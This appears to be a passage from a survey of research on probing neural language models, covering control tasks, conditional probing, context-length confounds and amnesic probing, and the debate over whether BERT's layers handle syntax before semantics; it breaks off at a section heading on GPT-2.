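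If 𝒱 contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, processing can add information. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, explain this with an encrypted document. The encrypted and readable versions carry the same information about the document's topic, but someone without the key can use only the readable one. Decryption makes the information usable, and the layers of a language model may do the same. Hewitt and colleagues accept Pimentel and colleagues' theorem and conclude that the purpose of probing was never to measure mutual information.

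This is a good reply, and the definition is still in use, for example in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026). The definition also makes clear that accessibility always depends on the family of probes. *Pareto Probing* (2020), a later paper by Pimentel and others, therefore trains many probes, keeps those that no other probe beats on both accuracy and simplicity, and compares representations by the whole resulting curve.

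Hewitt and colleagues then returned to the question that ELMo's layers had raised. Researchers often subtract the score for plain word vectors from the score for a layer. That can mislead. A layer that encoded only the tags of ambiguous words, which are a small minority, would score below the word vectors, although it had exactly the information they lack. Conditional probing gives the word vectors *B* to both probes, so that the layer φ(*X*) only has to supply what is missing:

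$$\mathrm{Perf}\big([B;\phi(X)]\big) - \mathrm{Perf}\big([B;\mathbf{0}]\big)$$

Perf is the probe's performance, the brackets join two vectors into one, and **0** is a vector of zeros that fills the empty place. These are the results for ELMo with linear probes, in bits of usable information.

| Property | Subtraction, layer 1 | Subtraction, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
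|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, finer tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency labels | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Giving both probes the word vectors removes at least half of layer 1's lead on parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang's guess was therefore largely right, although layer 1 stays slightly ahead. Layer 1 also leads on sentiment, which is a matter of meaning, and adding the word vectors changes that lead little.

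In RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT, the ordinary comparison shows part-of-speech information declining in the later layers. Conditional probing shows that only the information available from the word vectors declines, while the information that depends on context remains accessible much deeper into the network. The difference between layers also shrinks for dependency labels, but the pattern across layers stays the same for entities and sentiment. Word classes therefore seemed to belong to the lower layers partly because information about the words themselves gradually becomes less accessible in the higher layers.

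### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues liked the idea of a baseline but disagreed with the design of control tasks. Real language is ambiguous, whereas in a control task "love" always has the same label. The best possible solution to a control task is a lookup table that needs no training, so choosing a probe for its selectivity means choosing one that is bad at memorizing, even though memorizing is part of knowing a language. They also drew the opposite conclusion from the example of names ending in -s. The larger probe was more accurate overall, so in their view it gives a less misleading picture of what the model encodes.

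Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang. They split a probe's average error (its cross-entropy) into three parts:

$$\text{error} = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q_\theta)$$

The last term measures how far the probe's predictions $q_\theta$ are from the best possible ones, $p$. The error can be low because the representation is informative or because the probe has learned the task well, so the distinction between the two, which Pimentel and colleagues had rejected, is real.

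Zhu and Rudzicz also argued that control tasks are equivalent to Pimentel and colleagues' alternative, which alters the representation instead of the labels. Their evidence is weak. Across more than 10,000 probe settings in three languages, the rank correlation between the two criteria was between 0.09 and 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement. They call this high agreement because the accuracy and error versions of a single criterion correlated just as poorly. Their derivation also assumes that the representation has no information about the control labels. This assumption usually fails, because a word determines its control label and the word can usually be recovered from the hidden state.

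In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) replaced the probe with a prompt. They gave GPT-2 a string of trained vectors followed by a sentence and a phrase from it, and GPT-2 had to output the phrase's label as its next token. They compared this method with two ordinary probes, on both the trained GPT-2 and a copy with random weights.

| Method | Tagging, trained GPT-2 | Control, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity | Tagging, random GPT-2 | Control, random GPT-2 |
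|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Neural-network probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

By selectivity, prompting looks like the method most prone to learning the task by itself. With random weights, though, it did hardly better than always giving the most common tag, which would score 12.6%, while the ordinary probes still learned a good deal. Li and colleagues concluded that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe. (The linear probe used only GPT-2's last layer and the neural network a blend of all of them, so those two rows differ in more than the probe's capacity.)

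Hewitt and Liang had written that only the probe can learn a control task, but their explanation of ELMo's layers already assumed that the hidden states affect control accuracy. A gap in control accuracy between two ordinary probes on the same layer does reflect the probes, because the hidden states are identical, but when one probe design is used on two layers, the gap reflects the layers. Selectivity is therefore a reasonable guide for choosing a probe but an ambiguous one for ranking layers.

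### Control tasks in 2026

Control tasks have become standard advice. Barez and colleagues put them first in their list of standards for probing studies and consider comparing layers an appropriate use of probes. They describe the method only as assigning random labels to inputs, and don't mention that each word type keeps its label, which allows a probe to succeed by memorizing.

*Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) uses a control task that draws a new random label for every token. Nothing the control probe learns can carry over to the test data, so its score stays at chance. Selectivity, which is accuracy minus the control score, therefore gives no more information than accuracy alone. In one comparison between two points in a model, accuracy rose by 26.71 points and selectivity by 26.70.

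Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) adapted the idea to a different shortcut in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They took hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning and copied each one into a run where the model had to answer immediately, then trained a probe to predict which copies would produce the right answer. Copies from earlier positions in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. One control gave every position its own random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the real probes averaged 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and these controls averaged 0.62 and 0.55, which indicates that position explains only part of the result.

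*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a similar control for small models trained on formal tasks, such as tracking whether a count is odd or even. It swaps whole label sequences between inputs, which preserves any link between position and label that a probe could use to guess. In every layer, the control scores stayed at the level a probe could reach from position alone, so here they could not change the ranking of the layers.

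Word-type controls are still in use, but their results need careful interpretation. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) measures how decodable a property is by its selectivity, and tracks this through the training of two models. Selectivity was negative throughout for two syntactic properties, the distance between a word and the word it depends on, and the word's depth in the parse tree. Both depend more on the sentence than on the word, so probes predicted the random labels more accurately than the real values. The negative scores don't mean that the models lacked this information, and selectivity for both properties rose steadily during training.

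Some researchers leave out control tasks. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count the letters in words, argues that its probes have no pairing of words and labels to memorize. It uses a single linear layer, the simplest probe available and the most selective kind in Hewitt and Liang's tests.

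## Re-examining the evidence for a layer order, 2020 to 2022

Researchers used control tasks and information theory to question probe scores in general. Others in the same years examined whether the layer order appears in other languages and models, whether something other than the difference between grammar and meaning could produce it, and whether the published numbers support it. *BERTnesia* (2021), a study of factual knowledge in BERT, reports that there was still no consensus on which layers hold semantics.

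### The order in Dutch, and inside a single task

In *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) probed two 12-layer models on Dutch text: BERTje, a BERT trained on Dutch, and multilingual BERT, trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. They found that parts of speech, dependencies, entities and coreference followed roughly the order that Tenney and colleagues had reported for English. Switching from encyclopedia articles to news barely changed the mixing weights, so the result didn't depend on one collection of texts.

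However, the order they found covers a narrow range, with the weights for every task peaking between layers 5 and 9. The peaks always came earlier in multilingual BERT than in BERTje. De Vries and colleagues also give the English order as parts of speech, entities, dependencies and coreference, but the abstract of the English study puts parsing before entities. The pipeline is easier to confirm if either order counts.

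They then looked more closely at part-of-speech tagging, using 13 probes for each of the two models, one for the word vectors and one for each of the 12 layers. All 26 probes gave the right tag for 85% of the test words, so the analysis focused on the 1,720 words that at least one probe got wrong. On these words, scores for small, fixed classes such as pronouns and determiners rose until about layer 6 and then stayed level. Scores for nouns reached a high level early, while scores for verbs kept rising for more layers. Scores for adjectives and adverbs peaked and then declined. For some words, the predicted tag switched back and forth between layers. BERTje's probes correctly labeled "Duitstalig" (German-speaking) as an adjective in the lowest layers, as a proper noun in layers 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and as an adjective again near the top.

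A single peak for part-of-speech tagging is therefore an average over word classes with different curves. The selection exaggerates the differences because it includes only words that at least one probe got wrong. For most Dutch words, the tag never changed. But the easy words can't show where a model resolves anything, because the word alone is usually enough to determine the tag.

Semantic roles had no single location either. In *A Matter of Framing*, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020) probed multilingual BERT with three sets of role labels for the same sentences. In "Maria sold her car", Maria has a numbered role in PropBank, is the agent in VerbNet, and is the seller in FrameNet. PropBank's labels are the closest to syntax and FrameNet's are the most semantic. The probe learned separate mixing weights for the verb and the participant.

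For participants, the probes drew mostly on the same layers as a dependency probe, whichever labels they had to predict. For verbs, English PropBank probes again used the same layers as dependency probes, but FrameNet and VerbNet probes used lower ones, which probes also used to identify the word itself. Kuznetsov and Gurevych explain that FrameNet and VerbNet roles depend on the sense of the verb, and infer that the lower layers encode it. Results for German PropBank resembled those for FrameNet, probably because its creators had converted its labels from FrameNet's.

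So the probe relied on lower layers for the more semantic labels, the opposite of what the layer-order view predicts. Kuznetsov and Gurevych still thought their results as a whole fit a pipeline, since simple word-level tasks used early layers and sentence inference used late ones. They argued that a study of "semantic roles" is always a study of one particular annotation scheme.

### Context length as an alternative explanation

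Earlier studies had not established whether some tasks are handled in higher layers because they concern meaning or because they involve words that are far apart. Slobodkin and colleagues measured how much this distance mattered.

They repeated the expected-layer experiment on BERT-base with seven of the original eight tasks, leaving out part-of-speech tagging. For each example they recorded the context length, which is the distance from the start of the first span to the end of the last. When they included longer examples, the expected layer rose for coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations. Context length is therefore a mediator, meaning that the task affects the length of the examples, which in turn affects the expected layer.

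A mediator can reverse a comparison. Suppose that two tasks have these expected layers:

| | Short examples | Long examples |
|---|---|---|
| Task A | 3 | 6 |
| Task B | 4 | 7 |

Task B comes one layer later than task A for both short and long examples. But if a dataset has only long examples of A and only short examples of B, the expected layer will be 6 for A and 4 for B, and A will seem to come later. Slobodkin and colleagues found this reversal in real data. When they compared dependencies and entities within the same range of lengths, dependencies had the lower expected layer in every range. But dependencies had the higher one when they all spanned at least nine words and the entities all spanned three to five.

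To compare two tasks fairly, they calculated the natural direct effect, which is the difference that remains when both tasks have the same mix of lengths:

$$\mathrm{NDE}_{t_1 \to t_2} = \sum_{c} \big( \bar{E}_\Delta[\ell \mid c, t_2] - \bar{E}_\Delta[\ell \mid c, t_1] \big)\, P(c \mid t_1)$$

Here *c* is a range of context lengths, $\bar{E}_\Delta[\ell \mid c, t]$ is the expected layer of task *t* for examples in that range, and $P(c \mid t_1)$ is the share of task $t_1$'s examples that fall in that range. In the invented example, the effect of moving from A to B is 1 regardless of the shares.

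For the real tasks, equalizing the lengths made one gap between tasks more than 50 times as large and shrank another by 86%. The first ratio is so large because the two tasks were nearly tied to begin with. The gap changed by 1.24 layers, so it must originally have been about 0.025 layers. The second result is more damaging to the pipeline interpretation, because the gap fell from about 0.85 layers to about 0.12. The order of some pairs of tasks also reversed.

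Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks by choosing different lengths for each task. The ranking is supposed to describe the model, yet it varies a lot with the lengths chosen. Still, 196 is only 4% of the 5,040 possible rankings, so the tasks themselves constrain the order considerably.

The two reversals the study describes in detail are consistent with syntax coming first. At every length, dependencies had a lower expected layer than entities, and constituents had a lower one than semantic roles. The order reversed only when the syntactic examples were long and the entity or semantic role examples were short or fairly short. The study shows that the published order alone doesn't establish an effect of task type, because nobody had held length constant, but it doesn't show that length accounts for the whole order.

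Another limitation is that, for entities, the length measure covers only the name, even though deciding whether "toronto" is a city or a team can depend on words anywhere in the sentence. The control therefore works better for tasks that link two spans than for tasks that label one. Slobodkin and colleagues also trained each probe on examples of all lengths and sorted only the test examples by length, so a probe may have handled long examples badly because it saw few of them in training.

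### BERT's relatives

If the layer order came from the nature of language, other models trained on text should share it. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) compared BERT-base with XLNet and ELECTRA, two related models of the same size. XLNet predicts the words of a sentence in shuffled order, and ELECTRA learns to detect words that another network has replaced.

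Fayyaz and colleagues first had to abandon mixing weights, which a probe learns in order to blend the vectors from different layers. A layer's contribution to the blend is its weight multiplied by its vectors, so if one layer's vectors are a tenth as long as the others', the probe must give it ten times the weight to draw on it equally. XLNet's word vectors are far shorter than its hidden states. Toshniwal and colleagues concluded in 2020 that XLNet relies heavily on its word vectors for coreference, but Fayyaz and colleagues argue that the probe was only compensating for those vectors' short length. This objection barely affects the original BERT results, because BERT's vectors have similar lengths in all layers, but such differences in length make comparisons of mixing weights between models unreliable.

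Instead, they probed each layer separately and measured description length. They report it as compression, the number of bits the labels need without a probe divided by the number they need with one. These are the layers where compression was highest:

| Task | BERT | XLNet | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Semantic roles | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Entities | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Relations | 9 | 10 | 8 |
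| Coreference | 9 | 9 | 10 |

Semantic roles peak before dependencies in all three models, although the margin in BERT is tiny (compression for semantic roles is 13.94 at layer 7 and 13.88 at layer 8). This is the reverse of the classical pipeline, which needs the parse before it can assign semantic roles. Coreference peaks late in all three models, though XLNet's curve is almost flat from layer 4 to layer 9. Entities peak at layer 9 in BERT but at layer 4 in XLNet, so where they peak depends on the model as well as the task.

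Fayyaz and colleagues emphasize a different result, that linguistic knowledge is concentrated in earlier layers in XLNet and in deeper ones in ELECTRA. They summarize it with a center of gravity based on compression. For dependencies, the centers in their figures are about 6.1 in XLNet, 6.5 in BERT and 6.7 in ELECTRA, a small spread for models with 12 layers. The compression curves differ more, especially in the top layers. Compression for dependencies falls from a peak of 14.1 to 7.3 at layer 12 in XLNet, but only from 16.2 to 13.6 in ELECTRA.

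They suggest that the training task causes this difference. BERT and XLNet have to predict a specific word, so their last layers return to encoding word identity, while ELECTRA has to judge whether a word fits and can use the whole context through its last layer. This hypothesis is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it because it includes only one model per training task and the models also differ in other ways.

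Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, measured how many neurons, or individual vector entries, a probe needs to do nearly as well as it does with the whole network. Of the 9,984 neurons across BERT's layers, a probe needed about 400 each for parts of speech and semantic tags. It needed 1,000 for chunking and 1,500 for supertagging. The difference between grammatical and semantic word labels mattered little, as in the paired tasks that Liu and colleagues had tested in 2019.

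Durrani and colleagues did find more neurons specialized in single words in the lower layers and more specialized in syntax in the higher ones. But most of the evidence that linguistic knowledge sits in particular layers had come from BERT, and they found that BERT spread its linguistic information more widely than the other three models they tested. XLNet kept different properties in more separate neurons and layers.

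### Where information is gained

In a classical pipeline, the tagger's place is the step that adds the tags, not the later steps that receive them. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, built a set of metrics on this distinction. In their notation, $\mathrm{Acc}(l_i)$ is a probe's accuracy on layer *i*, layer 0 is the word vectors, and square brackets join two vectors:

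$$\mathrm{GBP}_i = \mathrm{Acc}(l_i) - \mathrm{Acc}(l_0) \qquad \mathrm{GCP}_i = \mathrm{Acc}([l_i; l_0]) - \mathrm{Acc}(l_0)$$

$$\mathrm{LBP}_i = \mathrm{Acc}(l_i) - \mathrm{Acc}(l_{i-1}) \qquad \mathrm{LCP}_i = \mathrm{Acc}([l_i; l_{i-1}]) - \mathrm{Acc}(l_{i-1})$$

The two global metrics in the first line compare each layer with the word vectors. GBP is the ordinary comparison, and GCP is the conditional probing of Hewitt and colleagues. The two local metrics make the same comparisons with the layer immediately below. To compare tasks, Kunz and Kuhlmann also divided each layer's LCP by the total over all layers, counting losses as zero. They call the result emergent information:

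$$\mathrm{EMI}_i = \frac{\max(0, \mathrm{LCP}_i)}{\sum_{k=1}^{L} \max(0, \mathrm{LCP}_k)}$$

Choosing the baseline still requires judgment. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) proposes that researchers choose it based on their scientific question and also estimate a ceiling, which is the best prediction possible from the full input.

Kunz and Kuhlmann tested seven BERT models, each trained on a different language, on two pairs of tasks. The first pair was tagging the part of speech of words with their usual tag and of words with an unusual one. If "run" is mostly a verb, then its tag in "The run was long" is unusual and can be identified only from context. The second pair was finding the position of a word's parent in the parse and finding that of its grandparent. In "Maria sold her car", the parent of "her" is "car" and its grandparent is "sold". Kunz and Kuhlmann expected the second task in each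 pair to come in a later layer. The table gives the layer with the highest value, averaged over the seven models.

| Metric | Usual tag | Unusual tag | Parent | Grandparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBP | 3.6 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| GCP | 7.3 | 7.6 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| LBP | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| LCP | 2.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

The global metrics show the expected order and peak around the middle of the network. The local metrics peak in the first two or three layers and put unusual tags before usual ones. This makes sense because a word first receives information from its neighbors in the first layer. That information helps most with unusual tags, such as "run" as a noun, because the usual tags were mostly right already.

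On average, the first three layers supplied 76% of the emergent information for usual tags and 77% for unusual ones, compared with 67% for parents and 61% for grandparents. Parents still come before grandparents by this measure, which partly supports the expected order. But if most of the gain comes from the first layers that add context, the features a probe relies on may be simpler than the task names suggest.

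Kunz and Kuhlmann write that earlier work had looked only at where overall information was highest. But Tenney and colleagues had also reported differential scores, which agree with the new metrics. In BERT-large, the largest gain on each of the eight tasks came within the first four of 24 layers.

The results also varied between languages. Layer 1 supplied 55% of the emergent information for unusual tags in the Finnish model and 3% in the Turkish one. The models differ in training data and other details as well as language, so Kunz and Kuhlmann decline to explain the variation. They add that information in the residual stream can skip a layer and become readable again later, so comparing each layer with only the previous one would wrongly count that information as new. The study does show that a peak in the middle layers is poor evidence that those layers produced the information, but it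 can't settle whether meaning comes later, because all four tasks are syntactic.

### Testing the published numbers

Niu and colleagues re-examined the two 2019 papers using statistics instead of visual inspection. For the ten tasks of Jawahar and colleagues, they compared the predicted order (surface tasks first, then syntactic, then semantic) with the order of the tasks when ranked by best layer. They measured the agreement with Kendall's τ, which ranges from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order.

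Kendall's τ compares the tasks in pairs. A pair counts as concordant (*C*) if the two rankings put it in the same order, and as discordant (*D*) if they disagree. The version that allows for ties is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(N - T_1)(N - T_2)}}$$

where *N* is the number of pairs and $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the numbers of pairs that tie in each ranking. With all ten tasks there are 45 pairs, of which 24 are concordant and 3 discordant:

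$$\tau = \frac{24 - 3}{\sqrt{31 \times 40}} = 0.596$$

That is a moderate correlation, but 16 of the 24 concordant pairs include a surface task, because both surface tasks peak below all the others. Without them, 8 pairs are concordant and 3 discordant:

$$\tau = \frac{8 - 3}{\sqrt{15 \times 23}} = 0.269$$

Niu and colleagues tried a second method that gives every task a different layer and chooses the assignment with the highest combined accuracy. With this method, the correlation was 0.455 with the surface tasks and 0.049 without them. The second figure depends on the artificial requirement that tasks not share a layer, which moves the tense task from layer 9 to layer 5, where its accuracy is nearly the same. Either way, the difference between surface features and everything else remains, but the difference between syntax and semantics is weak.

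The strength of the correlation again depends on which tasks count as semantic. A reviewer objected that tense and the grammatical number of subjects and objects are arguably syntactic. Niu and colleagues agreed but kept the original groups. If the two number tasks move to the syntactic group, τ for the eight tasks rises from 0.269 to 0.70. If tense moves as well, τ is 0.60, although only two semantic tasks then remain. The low correlation is therefore weak evidence against the layer-order view.

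Niu and colleagues numbered the pipeline paper's eight tasks in pipeline order and calculated the Pearson correlation between this order and each of the paper's two metrics. Expected layer correlated very strongly with the order (*r* = 0.933, *p* = 0.0005), but center of gravity correlated only weakly (*r* = 0.319, *p* = 0.44).

Most of the difference comes from proto-roles and relations, the two tasks with nearly uniform mixing weights. For the other six tasks, the correlation between pipeline order and center of gravity is 0.87. The claim about the classical steps is therefore better supported than 0.319 suggests, but this metric no longer supports the wider claim that more semantic tasks come later.

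Niu and colleagues also reject expected layer as a measure. Layer numbers are ordinal, so they give a sequence but do not guarantee equal steps. The change from layer 1 to layer 2 may be much larger than that from layer 20 to layer 21, but an average treats them as equal. Niu and colleagues call the metric "layer torque" because a small gain in a high layer can pull the average up, much as a small weight at the end of a long lever can have a large effect.

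The objection to averaging layer numbers is fair, but it doesn't invalidate the metric. A layer number also counts the layers a text has passed through, and averaging these counts is fine as long as nobody reads the result as an amount of processing. Niu and colleagues also treat the pipeline's steps as equally spaced numbers in their own correlations. The scattered gains on the three most semantic tasks are a more serious problem for the metric.

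As an alternative that needs no averaging, they ranked the 24 layers by the size of their gains for each task and measured how closely the ranks followed depth. They worked from bar charts because the 2019 paper didn't print the scores. On this measure, later tasks in the pipeline still tended to gain more from deeper layers (*r* = −0.793, *p* = 0.02), but the pipeline order correlated slightly more strongly with how concentrated the gains were (*r* = −0.869, *p* = 0.005). With eight tasks, the difference between the correlations is too small to favor either explanation.

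Niu and colleagues conclude that the pipeline claim is "at best, inconclusive". They think the data fit equally well with surface, syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through all of BERT's layers, with the semantic information spread more evenly. The numbers support this conclusion, which is weaker than a refutation.

### GridLoc

Niu and colleagues also built a new probe, GridLoc, to look for structure that layer averages might hide. GridLoc calculates new mixing weights for every sentence rather than learning one set per task. Within each layer, a small recurrent network assigns a weight to every token, and the probe blends the tokens using these weights. The probe then assigns a weight to each layer and blends the layers. A classifier predicts the label from the result, and the weights show which tokens and layers it used.

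Niu and colleagues trained GridLoc on the ten tasks of Jawahar and colleagues, using 20 random starting points (seeds) with 30 rounds of training each, and recorded the most heavily weighted layer after every round. Kendall's τ was 0.503 for all ten tasks and 0.134 without the surface tasks, which again formed a separate group at the bottom. Niu and colleagues consider this test more robust because it has 600 measurements per task. They reduce the noise in each task's position, but the order still depends on the same ten tasks and the same disputed groups. The measurements also include early rounds of training, and in the one run plotted, the weights took about 15 rounds to settle.

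The layer weights varied widely from sentence to sentence. For detecting swapped words, the top layer had a standard deviation across sentences of 2.16 layers with one seed and 0.78 with another. The standard deviation was above one layer in six of the ten tasks, and for tense it was 2.36. Differences of this size are larger than the gap between syntactic and semantic tasks in the original study. Reporting a single number for where BERT handles tense hides this variation, and a study with one seed can't detect all of it.

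The token weights were much steadier. For nine tasks, GridLoc usually gave the most weight to the same token in every layer, and the choice made linguistic sense: the verb or its ending for tense, the conjunction for swapped clauses, and the replaced word for the odd-word task. The token a probe used was more informative than the layer. However, these are probe weights, and researchers disagree about how well such weights reflect importance.

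The exception was the depth of the parse tree, for which GridLoc attended to different kinds of words at different layers. Prepositions received the most weight at layer 3.19 on average, and nouns at layer 7.33. Niu and colleagues say they don't know how this helps to predict depth, and the correlations between word class and layer were moderate, at most 0.48. But the Dutch study, which used an ordinary part-of-speech probe, had also found that word classes followed different curves across the layers. In both cases, information from one step of the pipeline was spread across several layers.

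## Testing whether models use what probes find, 2020 to 2022

A probe can find information in a model's hidden states that the model doesn't use to make predictions. Between 2020 and 2022, several groups tested whether models used such information by altering it in the hidden states and checking whether the output changed. They found that BERT uses grammatical information, but often only at certain layers, even when probes could detect it at nearly all of them.

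### Properties that a task doesn't need

A network may not be using the information a probe decodes from it, because networks also encode information that doesn't help with their task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by making a property useless for the task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000 of the original 393,000. Because tense never varied, it couldn't help a network choose the right answer. For comparison, they trained the same networks on a random sample of equal size, in which tense did vary. They repeated the experiment with the grammatical number of the subject and of the direct object.

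They then probed both sets of networks for the property, using new sentences in which it varied. These are the accuracies, in percent, for an LSTM that represents a sentence as the average of its hidden states. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Property varied in training | Property constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 |

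Across four kinds of network and all three properties, the largest gap was 2.6 points. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with, especially for tense. When Ravichander and colleagues trained this LSTM on the full data with random starting vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4% for tense, from 76.5% to 67.7% for subject number and from 72.3% to 63.9% for object number. These scores are still above chance, and whether the property had varied in training again made little difference.

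For a cleaner example, Ravichander and colleagues used an artificial task in which networks judged whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter *c* at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the *c* well above chance, although the letter was irrelevant to the task. Networks with smaller hidden states kept less of this information and did the task just as well.

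The experiments with real sentences are slightly less well controlled, because an automatic parser chose the pairs. Its tense labels matched those of the probing data only 89% of the time, so some present-tense pairs probably remained. The networks were also not transformers, and the study didn't compare layers, so it neither supports nor contradicts the layer-order view. But it undermines an inference on which that view often relied, that if a probe finds syntax at a layer, the model uses syntax at that layer. Predicting words often does require tense and number, so experiments are needed to determine whether a language model uses a given property.

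### How amnesic probing works

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) proposed testing whether BERT uses a property by removing it from the model's representations and checking whether the model gets worse at predicting words.

1. Run BERT over labeled text and save the hidden states at one layer.
2. Train a linear probe to predict the property. The probe's weights pick out certain directions in the hidden states, meaning particular weighted sums of their entries.
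3. Project the hidden states so that they no longer vary along those directions. The probe now has nothing to go on.
4. Train a new probe on the projected states, because other directions may carry the same information, and remove its directions as well. Repeat until a new probe scores within one point of always giving the most common label.
5. Put the projected states back into BERT, run any remaining layers and count how many words it still predicts correctly.

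For a property with two values, such as singular and plural, the probe has a single list of weights θ, and the projection in step 3 is

$$P = I - \frac{\theta\theta^{\top}}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}, \qquad h' = P_k \cdots P_2 P_1\, h$$

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and $P_1$ to $P_k$ are the projections from successive rounds. Suppose hidden states have only two entries and the probe's weights are (1, 1), so its score is the sum of the entries. The state (5, 1) scores 6 and (7, 3) scores 10. The projection turns both into (2, −2), which scores 0. The probe can no longer distinguish the two states, but the projection preserves the difference between each state's two entries, which is 4 in both cases.

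Erasing a property with more values requires removing more directions. To erase fine-grained part of speech, which has 45 tags, Elazar and colleagues removed 585 of the 768 dimensions of BERT-base's last layer over 13 rounds. Removing that many could hurt any model, so they also tried removing the same number of random directions. They counted a property as used by BERT only if removing it did more harm than removing the random directions.

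A second check was to give the correct label back to the model as an extra input and retrain the final prediction step. If accuracy recovers, the missing label is enough to explain the drop.

### What BERT lost

These results are for the last layer when the input included the word BERT had to predict. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

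| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Words correct after random removal | Words correct after removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 738 | 76.0 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Parts of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Parts of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Entities | 133 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
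| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of information that a probe can read but the model doesn't need for its predictions. A probe found them with about 84% accuracy, compared with about 59% for always giving the more common answer, yet removing this information made BERT's predictions very slightly better. Information about parts of speech and entities did matter, since removing it hurt predictions far more than removing random directions did.

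Elazar and colleagues also count dependency labels as important, but the evidence for this is weak. To remove the labels, they removed 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's representations, and BERT did almost as badly when they removed 738 random directions instead. When they hid the word BERT had to predict, as in most of its training, either removal cut its accuracy from 57% to 4.7%. By their own rule, that result gives no evidence that BERT uses dependency labels.

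They report that probe accuracy did not predict importance (the rank correlation was about 0.09 in magnitude, with *p* = 0.871). They measured importance as the total loss in word prediction, which includes damage that random removal would also have caused. Subtracting that damage raises the correlation to 0.58, but with only six properties, either correlation could be due to chance. The claim that probe accuracy and importance are unrelated is therefore less well supported than the finding about phrase boundaries, which shows that a model may not use a property even when a probe detects it accurately.

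The loss also varied widely between types of word. With the word hidden, removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags cut accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4% and on determiners from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. This difference makes sense, because knowing that the hidden word is a determiner leaves only a few candidates, while knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands. BERT also began to put content words where grammar required function words, replacing "and" with "rotate" and "a" with "final".

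### The same removal at each layer

Elazar and colleagues then removed properties from one layer of BERT-base at a time and let the remaining layers run as usual. They compared the loss at each layer with the loss from random removal.

| Property | Most important layer, word visible | Most important layer, word hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, 12 tags | 11 | 3, and again at 12 |
| Entities | 11 | 4 |
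| Start of a phrase | not reported | 5 and 7 |
| End of a phrase | not reported | 6 |

When the word was visible, removing part-of-speech information at layer 11 reduced performance by 41 points, and removing entity information there reduced it by 31. Tenney and colleagues, who also left words visible, had placed parts of speech in the earliest layers. A probe could identify parts of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer, so its results did not indicate that removing this information would have the largest effect at layer 11.

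When the word was hidden, parts of speech mattered in early layers, as in the classical pipeline, although probes detected them accurately only toward the last layers. But entities, the only property tested that is arguably semantic, mattered in earlier layers than phrase boundaries did. Neither setting shows BERT using syntax first and meaning later. This is only weak evidence against the layer-order view, because it rests on a few properties and the effect for the start of a phrase was small.

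The layer where removing a property does the most damage may also not be the layer where BERT uses it. BERT has nine layers left to rebuild information removed at layer 3, but only one after layer 11. Elazar and colleagues tested for this rebuilding with new probes on the layers above each removal. With the input words visible, removing part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers lowered later probe scores by only 6 to 13 points, while removing it from a higher layer lowered them by 17 to 46. The large effect at layer 11 may therefore be partly due to how few layers were left to rebuild the information.

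The pattern reversed when the word was hidden. After removal at layer 2, probes on the later layers were only 33% to 42% accurate, little better than the 32% from always guessing the most common tag. Elazar and colleagues don't explain the reversal. They ask researchers to distinguish more carefully between the two settings, because most probing studies leave words visible, while BERT learned mainly by predicting hidden ones.

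### Subject and verb in GPT-2

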